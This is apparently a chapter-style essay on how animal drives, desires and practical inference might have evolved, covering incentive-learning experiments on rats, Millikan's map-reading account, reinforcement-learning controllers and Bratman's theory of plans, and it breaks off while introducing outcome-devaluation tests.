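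## Desires without a known way to satisfy them

A person can have a desire for years without knowing how to satisfy it, just as they can remember a fact for years before finding a use for it. For instance, someone may want to be on better terms with a brother but have no idea how to go about it. A hungry rat pup with no nipple in reach, by contrast, already has a way of feeding, which is to suck, and lacks only the opportunity.

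### Need signals, drives, preferences and desires

An animal short of water can have up to four kinds of state that concern the shortage. They are easy to confuse because people may call any of them "thirst".

| State | What it adds | In an animal short of water |
|---|---|---|
| Need signal | registers that the body lacks something | the kidneys respond to more concentrated blood by saving water |
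| Drive | makes a set of responses ready | the animal drinks if it comes across water |
| Preference | ranks the available acts by how good their results are likely to be | the animal walks to a distant pool because a lion is lying beside the near one |
| Desire | represents an outcome and leaves the means open | the animal digs for water for the first time, after learning that there is water under the sand |

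Sterelny uses "preference" for states that represent goals, which are desires in the table's sense. The narrower use of the word comes from Spurrett's *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), where a system of preferences ranks actions and need not represent any goal.

A drive can't take the place of a desire when an animal has no response that serves its goal, because a drive specifies what to aim at only through the responses it makes ready. Without those responses, a drive such as thirst only signals that the body is short of water, which doesn't specify a solution. To have a goal in this case, the animal needs a state that itself represents the outcome that would count as success.

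A desire without a known way to satisfy it becomes useful when the animal learns a new fact. Suppose a thirsty animal watches another one dig in a dry riverbed until water seeps into the hole. If the thirsty animal represents water as its goal, learning that digging produces water is enough to start it digging. An animal with only a drive would have to dig by chance and drink before thirst could make it dig again.

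That second animal eventually succeeds, so trial and error can also lead to new means. The argument shows only that a goal has to represent its outcome for a new fact to help the animal before its first success.

### Ward's test for directive representations

Representing an outcome must involve more than tending to bring it about. The heart's contractions bring oxygen to the muscles, but they don't represent a command to deliver it. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey asked what job a state has to do in a system to count as a representation. Most of the answers concern states that describe the world. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks the same question about directive states.

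She answers that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. One state of a monkey's premotor cortex, for example, leads the monkey to grasp an object with whatever fingers and movements suit the object's shape. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. "Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This requirement excludes the brain activity that keeps people balanced when they throw a ball, because it contributes to many other actions in the same way.

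Ward's reason is that content should help explain something. If a state always produces the same behaviour, ordinary cause and effect fully explains it. If the behaviour varies with the circumstances but the outcome stays the same, we understand the behaviour better by saying that the state represents the outcome.

By this standard, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, even though neuroscientists speak of "motor commands". This largely removes the exception to Millikan's claim that a representation of a goal is useless until it combines with a representation of fact. A state that produces different behaviour in different circumstances has to combine with some information about those circumstances, though the information need not be a belief. Ward counts the bee's dance as a directive representation because bees reach the place it indicates by flying differently in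 different winds.

A thermostat is a good test of her answer. When the room cools, a switch closes and starts the boiler. The closed switch can warm the room in only one way, so it is a trigger. Ward says the same of the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms control the valve of a steam engine.

The thermostat's temperature setting is a harder case. Moving it from 20 to 21 degrees changes the outcome by one degree, so its contribution is specific. If the thermostat controls an air conditioner as well as a boiler, the setting also works through different behaviours, heating on some days and cooling on others. So by Ward's definition, a setting of 20 seems to represent a room at 20 degrees. Even if the thermostat controls only a boiler, running the boiler for ten minutes and running it for thirty could count as different behaviours.

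Ward recognises that how we count behaviours is a problem for her test. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two behaviours, the heart may pass. She suggests that the purpose of the explanation could determine which differences matter, or that behaviours could count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. Under the first suggestion, whether something is a representation depends on our interests, and she admits that the second needs more work.

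Accepting that the thermostat's setting represents a temperature would probably do little harm. The setting still falls well short of a desire, because the thermostat can't use new facts. Someone who wants a warm room and notices an open window can close it, while the thermostat can only run the boiler for longer.

Ward lists biological drives among the states whose status is unclear, and hunger gives a mixed result. A rat pup's hunger leads to feeding only through sucking, so it is a trigger. An adult rat's hunger meets Ward's condition because it can lead the rat to search, press a lever or dig up stored food. But it would also meet the condition if it only primed many separate habits, as in Millikan's hierarchies of affordances. The condition seems to be necessary for desire but not sufficient.

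### Sterelny's argument from transparency

If drives can do so much, it is not obvious why any animal came to have desires. Sterelny's explanation of belief begins with an outside world that is hard to read, partly because other organisms benefit from misleading an animal. He argues that this explanation doesn't carry over to desire. As Spurrett sets out the argument, it goes as follows:

1. The parts of one body share the same evolutionary interests, so none of them gains by deceiving the others.
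2. A shortage in the body has physical side effects, which can serve as signals of it. Selection should make these signals clearer and improve the systems that respond to them.
3. Signals of need will therefore tend to be easy to read, or *transparent*.
4. Where signals are transparent, simple responses to them work well. If two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can settle which one controls behaviour.
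5. So the pressures that favoured beliefs are missing inside the body, and desires need some other explanation.

Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on representations of drinks rather than on sensations of thirst. He concludes that desires are rare in other animals and that even people act on them only some of the time.

This argument relies heavily on deception, but even for belief, deception doesn't explain why one fact should come to guide many different acts. An animal with many possible acts has to choose among them, however clear its signals of need are. Spurrett notes that this looks like a reason for motivation to become more elaborate too, which is the inference Sterelny wants to reject.

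Sterelny thinks drives sometimes give way to desires. *Drives and Preferences* (2005) explains one of his reasons, which is that some goals are too complex for a drive. Food has a taste and a smell, but the situations that raise a primate's social status have no sensory pattern in common. A primate may gain status by grooming one animal, threatening another or staying out of a fight. To pursue status, it must track social relations, which it can do only by representing them.

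Another reason is that, in Sterelny's view, the strongest drive alone determines what an animal does. An animal with desires can act on the strongest one and still adjust what it does to suit the rest. He also thinks that desires can be learned, which would help an animal whose needs change or that has a need its ancestors never had.

Papineau doubts that any of this separates desires from drives. Sparrows that find food in a risky place call others to join them before they feed, so hunger and fear affect their behaviour at the same time. He expects the same of all animals, because one motive has to override another only when the two require incompatible acts. Simple animals can also acquire new wants. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on the way to food, it comes to value reaching the landmark, and will learn other behaviour just to reach it.

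Papineau concludes that people want more kinds of thing than gulls do because they can *represent* more kinds of thing, and that their motivation works in much the same way as gulls' does. This seems to be a good reply to the example of social status. A primate needs to understand many facts about its group to pursue status, but a fairly simple motive could make use of that understanding. We can't tell from the example whether the primate also represents higher status as an outcome before it knows how to get it.

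### Spurrett on unclear signals and unlike costs

Spurrett denies that the inside of the body is as transparent as Sterelny supposes, and argues that even if it were, animals would need more than a fixed ranking of drives.

Shared interests remove one source of bad signals but leave others. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Temperature is hard to register because the skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, and they are unevenly spread. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose and about four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. A body has to combine many such signals before it can register that it is too cold, much as the reed warbler has to combine cues about an egg. Better receptors would also take energy to build and run.

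In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett adds that the interests inside a body are not completely shared. Genes in one individual can conflict, and most large animals carry other organisms that may benefit from manipulating their host.

His other point, which matters more for the origin of desire, is that an animal could know its needs perfectly and still not know what to do, because most needs can be met in several ways and most acts have several good and bad effects. A cold animal can shiver, huddle or move. Food usually contains water, so eating also helps with thirst. A trip to a pool takes time, and the animal may meet a predator.

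Suppose a thirsty animal can go to a pool that offers 10 units of water or to a patch of juicy fruit that offers 9 units of water and 8 of food. With a fixed ranking that puts thirst above hunger, it will always choose the pool, and will give up all the food for one extra unit of water. An animal that weighs its needs can do better. If a unit of water is currently worth *w* times as much to it as a unit of food, the pool is the better choice only when

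10*w* > 9*w* + 8, or *w* > 8.

So the pool is worth choosing only when the animal is desperate for water. To judge this, the animal needs to value water and food on one scale. Spurrett argues that no single physical quantity can serve as that scale, because calories matter most on some days and water or time on others.

Brains seem to make such comparisons. In experiments by Platt and Glimcher, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one, and got juice as a reward. Before a monkey moved its eyes, the activity of the cells for each target varied with how much the monkey could expect to gain from looking there. Klein, Deaner and Platt later found that activity in such cells reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks.

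A fixed ranking uses fewer resources than preferences do, and is sometimes good enough. Sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including sea slug eggs. While a slug is laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it never has to weigh the eggs' value as food against their value as offspring. Spurrett claims only that selection will favour preferences when they bring in more than they use up.

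He goes further in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, where he argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief. His evidence is a family of learning methods from computer science called *model-free reinforcement learning*. In a very simple version, the learner stores one number for each act in each situation and changes it after every reward:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value)

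With *α* at 0.2, a starting value of 0 and a constant reward of 10, the value rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and keeps approaching 10. A learner that usually chooses the act with the highest value can become very good at some tasks, even though it stores nothing about what leads to what. The activity of dopamine cells in mammals resembles the difference between actual and expected reward in such methods, so at least some brains probably learn in a similar way.

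One objection is that the learner has to recognise its situation, and this recognition might already count as a simple belief. Spurrett replies that a state is too slight to be a belief if it lasts only as long as its cue and supports no inference.

If he is right, the transition from simple signals was easier than it first appeared, because an animal could benefit from ranking its acts long before it had any stored facts to combine with a goal. But a ranking of acts is not yet a desire, because the number stored for each act reflects how good the act has been, not what made it good. An animal with only these numbers could not want something that none of its acts had ever produced.

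Spurrett would not see this as a problem, since he thinks the core of the ordinary idea of desire is strength of motivation, and that planning is mainly an achievement of representation. He may be right about the ordinary idea, but his view does not explain the wish to square the circle.

### Schulz on desires as rules

The philosopher Armin Schulz comes closer to explaining such wishes. In *The benefits of rule following* (2013), he argues that Sterelny doesn't make clear what animals gain or lose by having desires, and he distinguishes desires from drives differently. On his account, a creature acting on drives reacts to the world with behavioural reflexes, while one with desires consults an explicit representation of what it ought to do, so it doesn't have to memorise a separate response to every state of the world.

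An animal that knows twenty places where there may be water could have a separate habit for each place, or a single rule, "go where the water is", which it combines with facts about where the water is now. When the water moves, only those facts have to change. The disadvantage is that the animal has to work out what the rule requires each time, and Schulz accepts that following rules is only sometimes worthwhile.

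An animal could also have a rule with no idea how to carry it out. "Raise your rank", for example, doesn't specify any movement. Other explicit rules do specify what to do, such as "When you hear the bell, press the lever". Schulz's definition therefore seems to include some states that are more like commands than desires. The rules that matter for the origin of desire are those that specify a goal.

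### Rats that had to taste the food first

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a need often doesn't produce the corresponding desire directly, so a thirsty rat may not want something it knows will quench its thirst. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* describes one of their main experiments, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so that the rats could learn nothing new about them during the test. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

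Before other rats ever saw the lever or the chain, sugar water and pellets appeared in their cage from time to time. Rats that had this experience when hungry later behaved just like the first group, but those that had it when thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. The rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is good in that state. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*.

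The result is hard to explain as a habit. When these rats drank sugar water while thirsty, there was no lever to press, so the experience can't have strengthened pressing directly. It must have changed how much they valued sugar water, and this value affected their behaviour once they knew that the lever produced the drink.

Changes in hunger have similar effects. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were full. They pressed as much as hungry rats did, unless they had previously eaten the food when full. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports a replication in which the effect of having eaten the food when full depended on how much the rats had been trained.

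Balleine also noticed that the full rats pressed the lever often but seldom went to the flap they then had to push open to reach the food. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but went to the flap often. So hunger affected the approach to the food at once, but it affected lever pressing only after the rat had tasted the food in its new state. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) therefore hold that needs control behaviour through two processes. One depends on cues that the animal associates with food or drink, and the other on the value it has learned to give the outcome of its act.

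Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He began to feel sick only when he came close to the stalls and saw the fruit. Until then he had been pursuing watermelon based on the value it had for him before he was sick.

These experiments suggest that an animal comes to desire a particular outcome by experiencing it, and that its need only determines which of the learned values applies. This explains how a rat's drive and desire can conflict. It also bears on Sterelny's argument, because a need signal can be completely reliable and still fail to guide the choice of an act. The thirsty rat's body was presumably signalling its lack of water reliably, and the rat knew that the lever produced sugar water, but it had not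 connected the two.

However, needs sometimes change behaviour without any such experience. Robinson and Berridge taught rats that had never lacked salt to expect a squirt of disgustingly salty water whenever a small stick came out of the wall. The rats came to avoid the stick. Injections then gave the rats a strong need for salt. The next time the stick appeared, they rushed over and gnawed at it, although they had never tasted salt when they needed it. Similarly, in an experiment with levers, rats that had learned, when thirsty, to work for both sugar water and salt water favoured the action that had produced sugar as soon as they were hungry. Robert Rescorla also reported results in the 1990s that cast doubt on whether incentive learning is always necessary.

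*Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* suggests that the important difference is how close the reward is. In the salt experiment, the stick came out eight seconds before the salt water, which arrived whatever the rat did. A rat that pressed a lever still had to walk to the flap and open it. On this proposal, innate circuits respond to what the animal expects in the next few moments, and anything more distant has only its learned value. In a 1995 experiment that supports this, experience of the food had little effect on acts just before eating and more on earlier ones. The lever and flap may therefore differ only in degree. But goals an animal knows no way of reaching are about as distant as goals can be, so they would depend on learned value on either account.

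Philosophers disagree about whether hunger is a desire. Patrick Butlin's *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) uses incentive learning to argue that desires and basic drives influence action in different ways. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that hunger is a desire to eat. People can shiver without deciding to, but they can't eat that way, so the body has to give them a motive. A hungry professor who is due at an examination can decide to eat later, which suggests that hunger is one reason among others and doesn't simply trigger a response.

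Both could be right about the cases they have in mind. A person knows what hunger is for and can infer that a meal she has never tried would satisfy it. When Balleine's rats became hungry, they could not use that change to update the value they placed on the food that the lever produced, so their hunger did not work like a desire for that food.

Incentive learning also cannot explain every human desire. A rat comes to want sugar water by drinking it, but people have wanted to square the circle, which nobody has ever done. People can want an outcome because of a description of it, or because it resembles something else they value. Learning from taste shows how an outcome can get a value of its own, separate from any act that leads to it. Wanting an outcome that no one has ever experienced also requires the ability to represent it by combining ideas the animal already has.

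## Practical inference and the intentions it produces

An animal that represents facts separately from its goals has to combine the two before it can act. For Millikan, the simplest process that could do this is an animal reading a map.

### A shared middle term

Suppose a bee has an inner map of the kind that Millikan credits to real bees. The map shows the hive 300 metres south of a pond. It can't tell the bee which way to fly, because it doesn't show where the bee is. The bee's eyes show a pond 100 metres to the west, but they don't show the hive. To get home, the bee has to recognise the pond it sees as the pond on the map:

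1. The hive is 300 metres south of the pond (map).
2. The pond is 100 metres west of me (perception).
3. So the hive is 300 metres south and 100 metres west of me.

The pond is what logicians call a *middle term*, an element that two premises share and the conclusion leaves out. Millikan counts the process as practical inference because two representations with overlapping content together determine how the bee flies. A map with the hive marked as the goal can't guide the bee unless the bee has also located itself on the map.

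The bee has to do more than add two distances, which a desert ant also does when it keeps a running tally from its nest. The bee must also work out whether two of its representations concern the same place. The ant never has to do this, because everything it adds starts from the nest. If the bee mistook another pond for the one on the map, it would calculate correctly but fly the wrong way.

Recognising the same thing again is therefore the central skill in Millikan's account. In an example she takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Oedipus did not know that his thoughts "Mother" and "Jocasta" were about one woman. He knew he was marrying Jocasta and presumably wanted not to marry his mother, but he could not recognise any term that the fact and the goal shared. An animal also needs this skill to make a map, since it can add a new landmark only by relating it to landmarks it recognises.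 It could store fragments, like overlapping sheets of a city map, and join two when it needs to, without assembling everything into one picture.

### Searching through outcomes

Once the bee has found its place on the map, one calculation gives it the direction of anything else there. Millikan argues that knowledge of what causes what can't be used this way. An animal that wants to be inside a certain kind of shelter might know the results of many acts, but each possible future branches into others, so no single calculation shows which acts lead to the shelter. The animal has to imagine one chain of acts after another until it finds one that ends there, as Dennett's Popperian creatures do. In the simplest case, it imagines the result of a single tempting act and then goes ahead or draws back.

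In *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, Springle recalls Millikan's earlier suggestion that practical reasoning is more like searching for a proof than like the proof itself, and that the search is largely trial and error. The example of the umbrella in the closet leaves out this search.

The search can be very long. If three acts are possible at every step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten acts. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive representations* that the number of imagined runs an agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the runs.

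If only a few situations can arise, an agent can evaluate them all together instead of trying chains one by one. It repeatedly updates its estimate of how good each situation is from its estimates for those that could follow. With 20 situations and three acts, one round takes roughly 3 × 20² = 1,200 small calculations, so ten rounds take about 12,000. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, describes how a network of neurons could do this in parallel. He adds that it would not work for chess, because a brain can't devote a neuron to every possible board position. Finding a route through space can also be hard, since a rat in a maze can't walk straight to the food however good its map is. Millikan's contrast seems right about open ground and about problems with a great many possible outcomes, but many problems fall between the two.

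People seem to keep the search short by relying partly on habit. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* reports an experiment with a three-step task, in which people looked some way ahead and then used a stored estimate of how good the resulting situation would be. They looked less far ahead under time pressure. With three acts to choose from at each step, looking three steps ahead means considering only 27 sequences.

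### A common format, and a way to notice mistakes

Someone who stores a fact without a use for it doesn't know which other facts it will have to combine with. Ideally, the fact could combine with any other that shares a term with it. Millikan thinks this requires a common format. If one premise were a mental diagram and the other a mental sentence, there could be no general rule for drawing a conclusion from them. Perception, by contrast, has to supply rich detail quickly about how things are positioned relative to the animal. She suggests this may be the fundamental difference between perception and thought.

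The bee joins a map to a view of a pond, so a common format isn't necessary for every inference. A special mechanism could connect those two formats. But connecting every pair of ten formats would take 45 mechanisms (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while translating each into a common format would take only ten. The case for a common format therefore gets stronger as an animal stores more kinds of information.

Stored facts also bring a risk of error that habits largely avoid. A bad habit wastes time and energy, which discourages the animal from repeating it, but a false belief about garden snails may never lead to a failed act. The animal could check the belief against later observations, but only if it can tell when the two conflict.

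In Millikan's example, a thinker infers that a wound will have closed by today because someone put balm on it yesterday. He then looks at it and doesn't see that it is closed. This doesn't show him that it *isn't* closed, since he might have failed to notice. Even seeing that the wound is open helps only if he treats "open" and "closed" as *contraries*, properties that one thing can't have at the same time, and responds by correcting whatever led him to the false conclusion. Bee dances have nothing like this. Two dances for different places don't conflict, because there may be nectar at both, and bees have no dance for telling each other that a place has no nectar. Explicit negation is a further step, because "not closed" attributes some contrary of "closed" to the wound without specifying which.

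Millikan concludes that an animal without negation could learn new concepts only if they were directly tied to action. She also proposes that people have "consistency testers". Shea illustrates these in *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts* with a woman who recognises her friend Hemara partly by her height, and then meets someone who seems to be Hemara but is short. At least one of the woman's ways of recognising Hemara, or of judging height, is probably faulty. According to the hypothesis, she automatically becomes less inclined to apply those concepts in those ways.

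If consistency testers exist, they give teleosemantics another way to explain how a belief with no practical use can have content. A person may read about monotremes, the egg-laying mammals, and never act on what she learns. But the mechanism that checks her judgements against one another still uses her concept of a monotreme, and it works properly only if she applies the concept to monotremes. Shea doubts that comparing judgements can settle what a concept is about as precisely as success in action can, and he notes that the hypothesis has had little attention and still needs experimental support. The need for some way to notice conflicts between judgements seems much better established than the existence of this mechanism.

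### Two levers and two foods

Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, the study of how agents can learn to choose well by trial and error, have made the difference between habit and practical inference precise enough to calculate. A *model-free* controller, the kind that Spurrett describes, stores only a value for each act. A *model-based* controller stores how likely each act is to lead to each outcome and, separately, how much each outcome is worth now. When it has to choose, it calculates

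value of an act = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome after the act × current worth of the outcome).

Suppose a rat has two levers. The left delivers food pellets on half of all presses, and the right delivers sugar water equally often. Pellets are worth 10 to the rat and sugar water is worth 6. After long training, both controllers value the left lever at about 5 and the right lever at about 3. Then, away from the levers, the rat eats some pellets and falls ill, so pellets become worth 0 to it.

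| Controller | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar water) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 5, as stored | 3, as stored | left |
| Model-based | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | right |

The model-free controller goes wrong because it stores the value 5 without recording that the value came from pellets. It can correct the value only after the rat presses the lever and gets a poor result. If each press closes a fifth of the gap between the stored value and the latest reward, the value of the left lever falls from 5 to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56. The rat has to press the left lever three times before the right lever has the higher value.

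The model-based controller does what the bee does with its map. "The left lever leads to pellets" and "pellets are worthless" share a middle term, the pellets. A rat that didn't recognize the pellets from the lever as the food that had made it ill would be in Oedipus's position and keep pressing. The calculation also assumes that the pellets have already lost their value to the rat. Experiments on incentive learning suggest that a real rat may have to taste the food again before that happens.

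A model-based controller can also assign a high value to an outcome that no known action produces, which is much like a desire with no known way to satisfy it.

Daw observes that learning is harder for a model-free controller, which has to learn the long-run value of each act from experience, but can then choose almost at once. A model-based controller can learn its probabilities simply by keeping track of what follows what, but it has to do a calculation whenever it chooses. If its probabilities for pellets, sugar water and nothing have to add up to 1, each pellet lowers its estimates for the other two outcomes. It therefore treats the outcomes as contraries, but only because they are fixed alternatives on a list. This would not help an animal discover that two of its own concepts conflict.

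Some methods fall between the two. The best known is the *successor representation*, which stores how often each later situation tends to follow an act, given how the agent usually behaves, but not the steps in between. The agent multiplies these frequencies by the current value of each situation, so it can respond at once when an outcome loses its value.

It does much worse when the steps change. Suppose the left lever now opens a door to a red room, which always has pellets, and the right lever opens a door to a blue room, which always has sugar water. The pellets are again worth 10 and the sugar water 6. In one test, the pellets become worthless. In another, both foods keep their worth but the experimenter swaps them, and the rat finds this out when the experimenter puts it directly into each room. The right lever is now the better choice in both tests.

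| Controller | Pellets become worthless: left, right | Foods swap rooms: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10, 6: presses left | 10, 6: presses left |
| Successor representation | 0, 6: presses right | 10, 6: presses left |
| Model-based | 0, 6: presses right | 6, 10: presses right |

After the swap, only the model-based controller can combine "the right lever leads to the blue room" with "the blue room has pellets". The successor representation stored a direct link from the right lever to sugar water, and it has to go through the whole sequence again to correct that link. People may rely on something like the successor representation. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people adapt more readily to changes in rewards than to changes in what leads to what.

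Because the successor representation depends on the agent's usual behaviour, it also depends on how the agent has explored. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, use this to explain the results of an experiment by Karn and Munn, in which rats explored a maze without food. Rats whose trials ended where the food would later be placed then learned to find it faster than rats that had explored for as long but whose trials could end anywhere. Both groups learned faster than rats that had not explored. Simulated agents with a successor representation showed the same pattern. So what a rat learns in a maze may depend more on its own behaviour than a map would.

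Another method could make an animal seem to reason about its needs. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that animals store a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and weight these values by current need. Suppose one lever has a food value of 8 and a water value of 1, and another has a food value of 2 and a water value of 6. A hungry animal will press the first lever, and will switch to the second as soon as it is thirsty instead. But if one of two equally nourishing foods made the animal ill, the stored values would not reflect this, because they don't record which food each lever delivers. Switching levers when needs change is therefore weaker evidence of practical inference than switching when one particular food loses its worth.

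### How general the reasoning has to be

A rat might be able to combine facts and goals when using the levers but not in any other situation. Some philosophers would deny that such a rat acts for reasons. They hold that having reasons requires concepts that a thinker can separate, recombine and apply to any subject, an ability the philosopher Susan Hurley calls "inferential promiscuity".

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that this requirement is too strict. In her view, an animal acts for its own reasons if it can make mistakes and if its goals and perceptions combine flexibly, so that one goal leads to different acts when the animal perceives different means. Neither condition requires abilities that apply to every subject, so an animal can have "islands of practical rationality".

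She imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, and works out that A dominates C, though it has never seen A and C together. It uses this conclusion sensibly for several purposes. Yet it might be unable to reason the same way about which of three trees has more fruit than another. Evolution could have provided the first ability without the second if rank mattered more to the monkey's ancestors.

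The condition about mistakes excludes the thermostat. Hurley argues that its dispositions alone don't distinguish between failing to reach one target and successfully pursuing another. For animals, she thinks evolutionary history can settle which is happening by giving their behaviour functions, as in Millikan's theory. But a thermostat also has a purpose, which comes from its designer. Excluding it therefore depends heavily on the greater internal complexity that Hurley requires, and she admits that she has no conclusive argument about how much is enough.

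A chimpanzee called Sheba may be a real case. Sarah Boysen offered her two dishes of sweets, gave another chimpanzee the dish Sheba pointed to, and gave Sheba the other. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount, so she kept getting the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had already learned, Sheba at once began pointing to the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba pointed to the larger amount again.

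Hurley thinks later tests count against the possibility that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from reaching for the larger pile. These tests paired one numeral with one pile of sweets. If the pull of the sweets were the problem, it should be worst in these pairs, where no other food competes with them. But three of five chimpanzees did as well with the mixed pairs as with two numerals. The other two performed at chance, so the evidence is only suggestive.

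People also reason better about some subjects than others. Peter Wason showed people four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but 90 to 95% of people choose D alone or D and 3. They do much better with a rule of the same form that says anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. If having reasons required being able to use them in every context where they apply, people would often not count as having them either. Hurley replies that people have general abilities but don't always exercise them, and that language gives us evidence of this that we don't have for other animals.

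She concedes that one could describe her animals as having rudimentary concepts instead of none, so part of the disagreement is about words. But her view makes the evolutionary puzzle easier to solve. If facts, goals and inference are useful only together, they could have developed together in one small area, such as rank or foraging, and spread to others later. The common format matters most for facts like the one about snails, which don't belong to any area where the thinker already knows what to do.

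### Intentions that direct and describe

A model-based controller acts as soon as it has calculated what to do, but people often finish their reasoning long before they can act on it. Someone who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday has to store that decision until then. A desire to visit would not be enough, because she may also want to stay at home on Friday, and she can reasonably want both. An *intention* is a commitment to one of them. In Millikan's account, practical inference combines beliefs and desires to produce intentions first and actions afterwards.

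Millikan thinks intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations, like the hen's food call. An intention directs the act, because its function is to bring the act about. It also describes the person's future, so she can plan around it. Philosophers often say that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that she will do it. Millikan proposes that this is a biological fact about how brains store intentions, whereas philosophers usually treat it as a point about the meaning of "intend".

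She argues that the woman's brain already contains a representation of what she is definitely going to do on Friday, which guides her actions. When someone invites her to dinner that evening, she has to take her visit into account. A separate belief that she will be at her sister's would take up space and need extra machinery, so a brain that evolved to reuse the existing representation would be more efficient. It would also avoid an error, since a separate belief could remain after she had dropped the plan.

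The argument makes a single representation plausible but doesn't show that people have one. It also seems to imply too much in some cases. A man may run for a train intending to catch it while thinking his chances are about even. If one state both directed his running and described his future, he would have to believe he was going to catch the train. Millikan could reply that the man intends only to try, though most people wouldn't put it that way.

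Millikan points out that an intention also differs from the hen's call in two ways. The intention describes the same thing it directs, the visit on Friday, while the call describes one thing and directs another. The call also fits the chicks' behaviour to the world, whereas the intention fits the woman's picture of the future to her goal.

A larger difference seems to be that a chick can use the call's information about food only by running to the food, while the woman can use "I'll be at my sister's on Friday" as a premise and conclude that she can't go to dinner, that she needs petrol and that the house will be empty. Her intention therefore isn't undivided in the way the call is, judged by what an animal can do with the parts. It looks more like one stored item with two uses, possible only because she can already reason from facts. If so, human intentions are a late development that reuses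 an old arrangement, not a survival of the earliest kind of representation.

Millikan finds a counterpart in language. An officer who says "You will report at 6 am sharp" uses the form of a statement to give an order. She suggests that such a sentence gives the hearer an intention directly, rather than a desire from which he must reason to an intention.

### Plans as fixed points

An intention describes the future reliably only if its owner usually sticks to it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) explains why she should. Unlike an ideal agent, a real one can't work out the best available course of action afresh at every moment, because reasoning takes time. The longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change and make its reasoning out of date. The paper proposes that the agent's existing plans should limit what it still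 has to think about, both as a design for artificial agents and as an account of human ones.

Once someone plans to attend a meeting, the plan affects her later reasoning in three ways. She has to work out how to get there in time, she has to rule out options that would make her miss the meeting, and she can reason on the assumption that she will be there. The third is the descriptive use of an intention that Millikan has in mind.

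Settling some decisions can greatly reduce the number of possibilities left to compare. If a person has four things to decide about her day and five options for each, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible days. Once she has made two of those decisions, only 25 remain.

To do this job, plans have to be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. They also have to be fairly stable, because an agent that constantly reconsiders its plans saves nothing by having them. And they have to be partial, since nobody can foresee the details of the distant future. A person can decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take to the shop and how to pay. Her plan is then consistent with spending all her cash at lunch, as long as the shop takes cards. But she has to fill in the details by the time she needs them, or the plan will fail.

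An agent with stable plans can stick to one it ought to drop, so Bratman and colleagues add a mechanism that makes it reconsider when certain events occur. The agent would normally ignore an invitation to coffee at the time of the meeting, but a fire alarm would make it reconsider. The mechanism has to respond to serious problems and good opportunities without making the agent deliberate about everything. Even a well-designed agent will sometimes ignore an option it would have preferred on reflection, which can be reasonable because considering every such option would take too long.

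Practical inference does not require intentions, since an animal could reason and act at once whenever it had a choice. Intentions become worthwhile when an agent's projects extend over time and when reasoning is slow compared with how fast things change. An agent with an intention also doesn't have to reason out every step. *What's Inside a Thinking Animal* (2014), also by Millikan, suggests that people carry out most everyday projects much as other animals do. They know roughly what has to come first and what comes next, and they fill in the rest by responding to opportunities for action they perceive on the way. Someone who has decided to hoe the garden or get dinner usually needs little or no further reasoning to do it.

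## Experiments on whether animals combine facts and desires

A rat that has gotten food by pressing a lever may keep pressing for one of two reasons. It may want the food and know that pressing produces it, in which case it combines a fact with a desire. Or each delivery of food may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever. People also have habits of the second kind, such as flicking the switch on entering a dark room even when they know the light is broken.

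The psychologist Edward Thorndike made the second explanation a general law in 1911. In his theory, food strengthens the link but does not become part of it, so the rat needs no information about what pressing leads to. Any test for practical inference has to rule this explanation out. Measuring how fast or skilfully the rat presses is not enough, because a strong habit could also produce fast and skilful pressing.

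### Making the reward unwanted

The standard test is *outcome devaluation*, which has three steps:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for a food.
2. Without letting the rat press, the experimenter makes the food unwanted. Usually the rat eats some and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Alternatively, it eats until it has had enough of that food.
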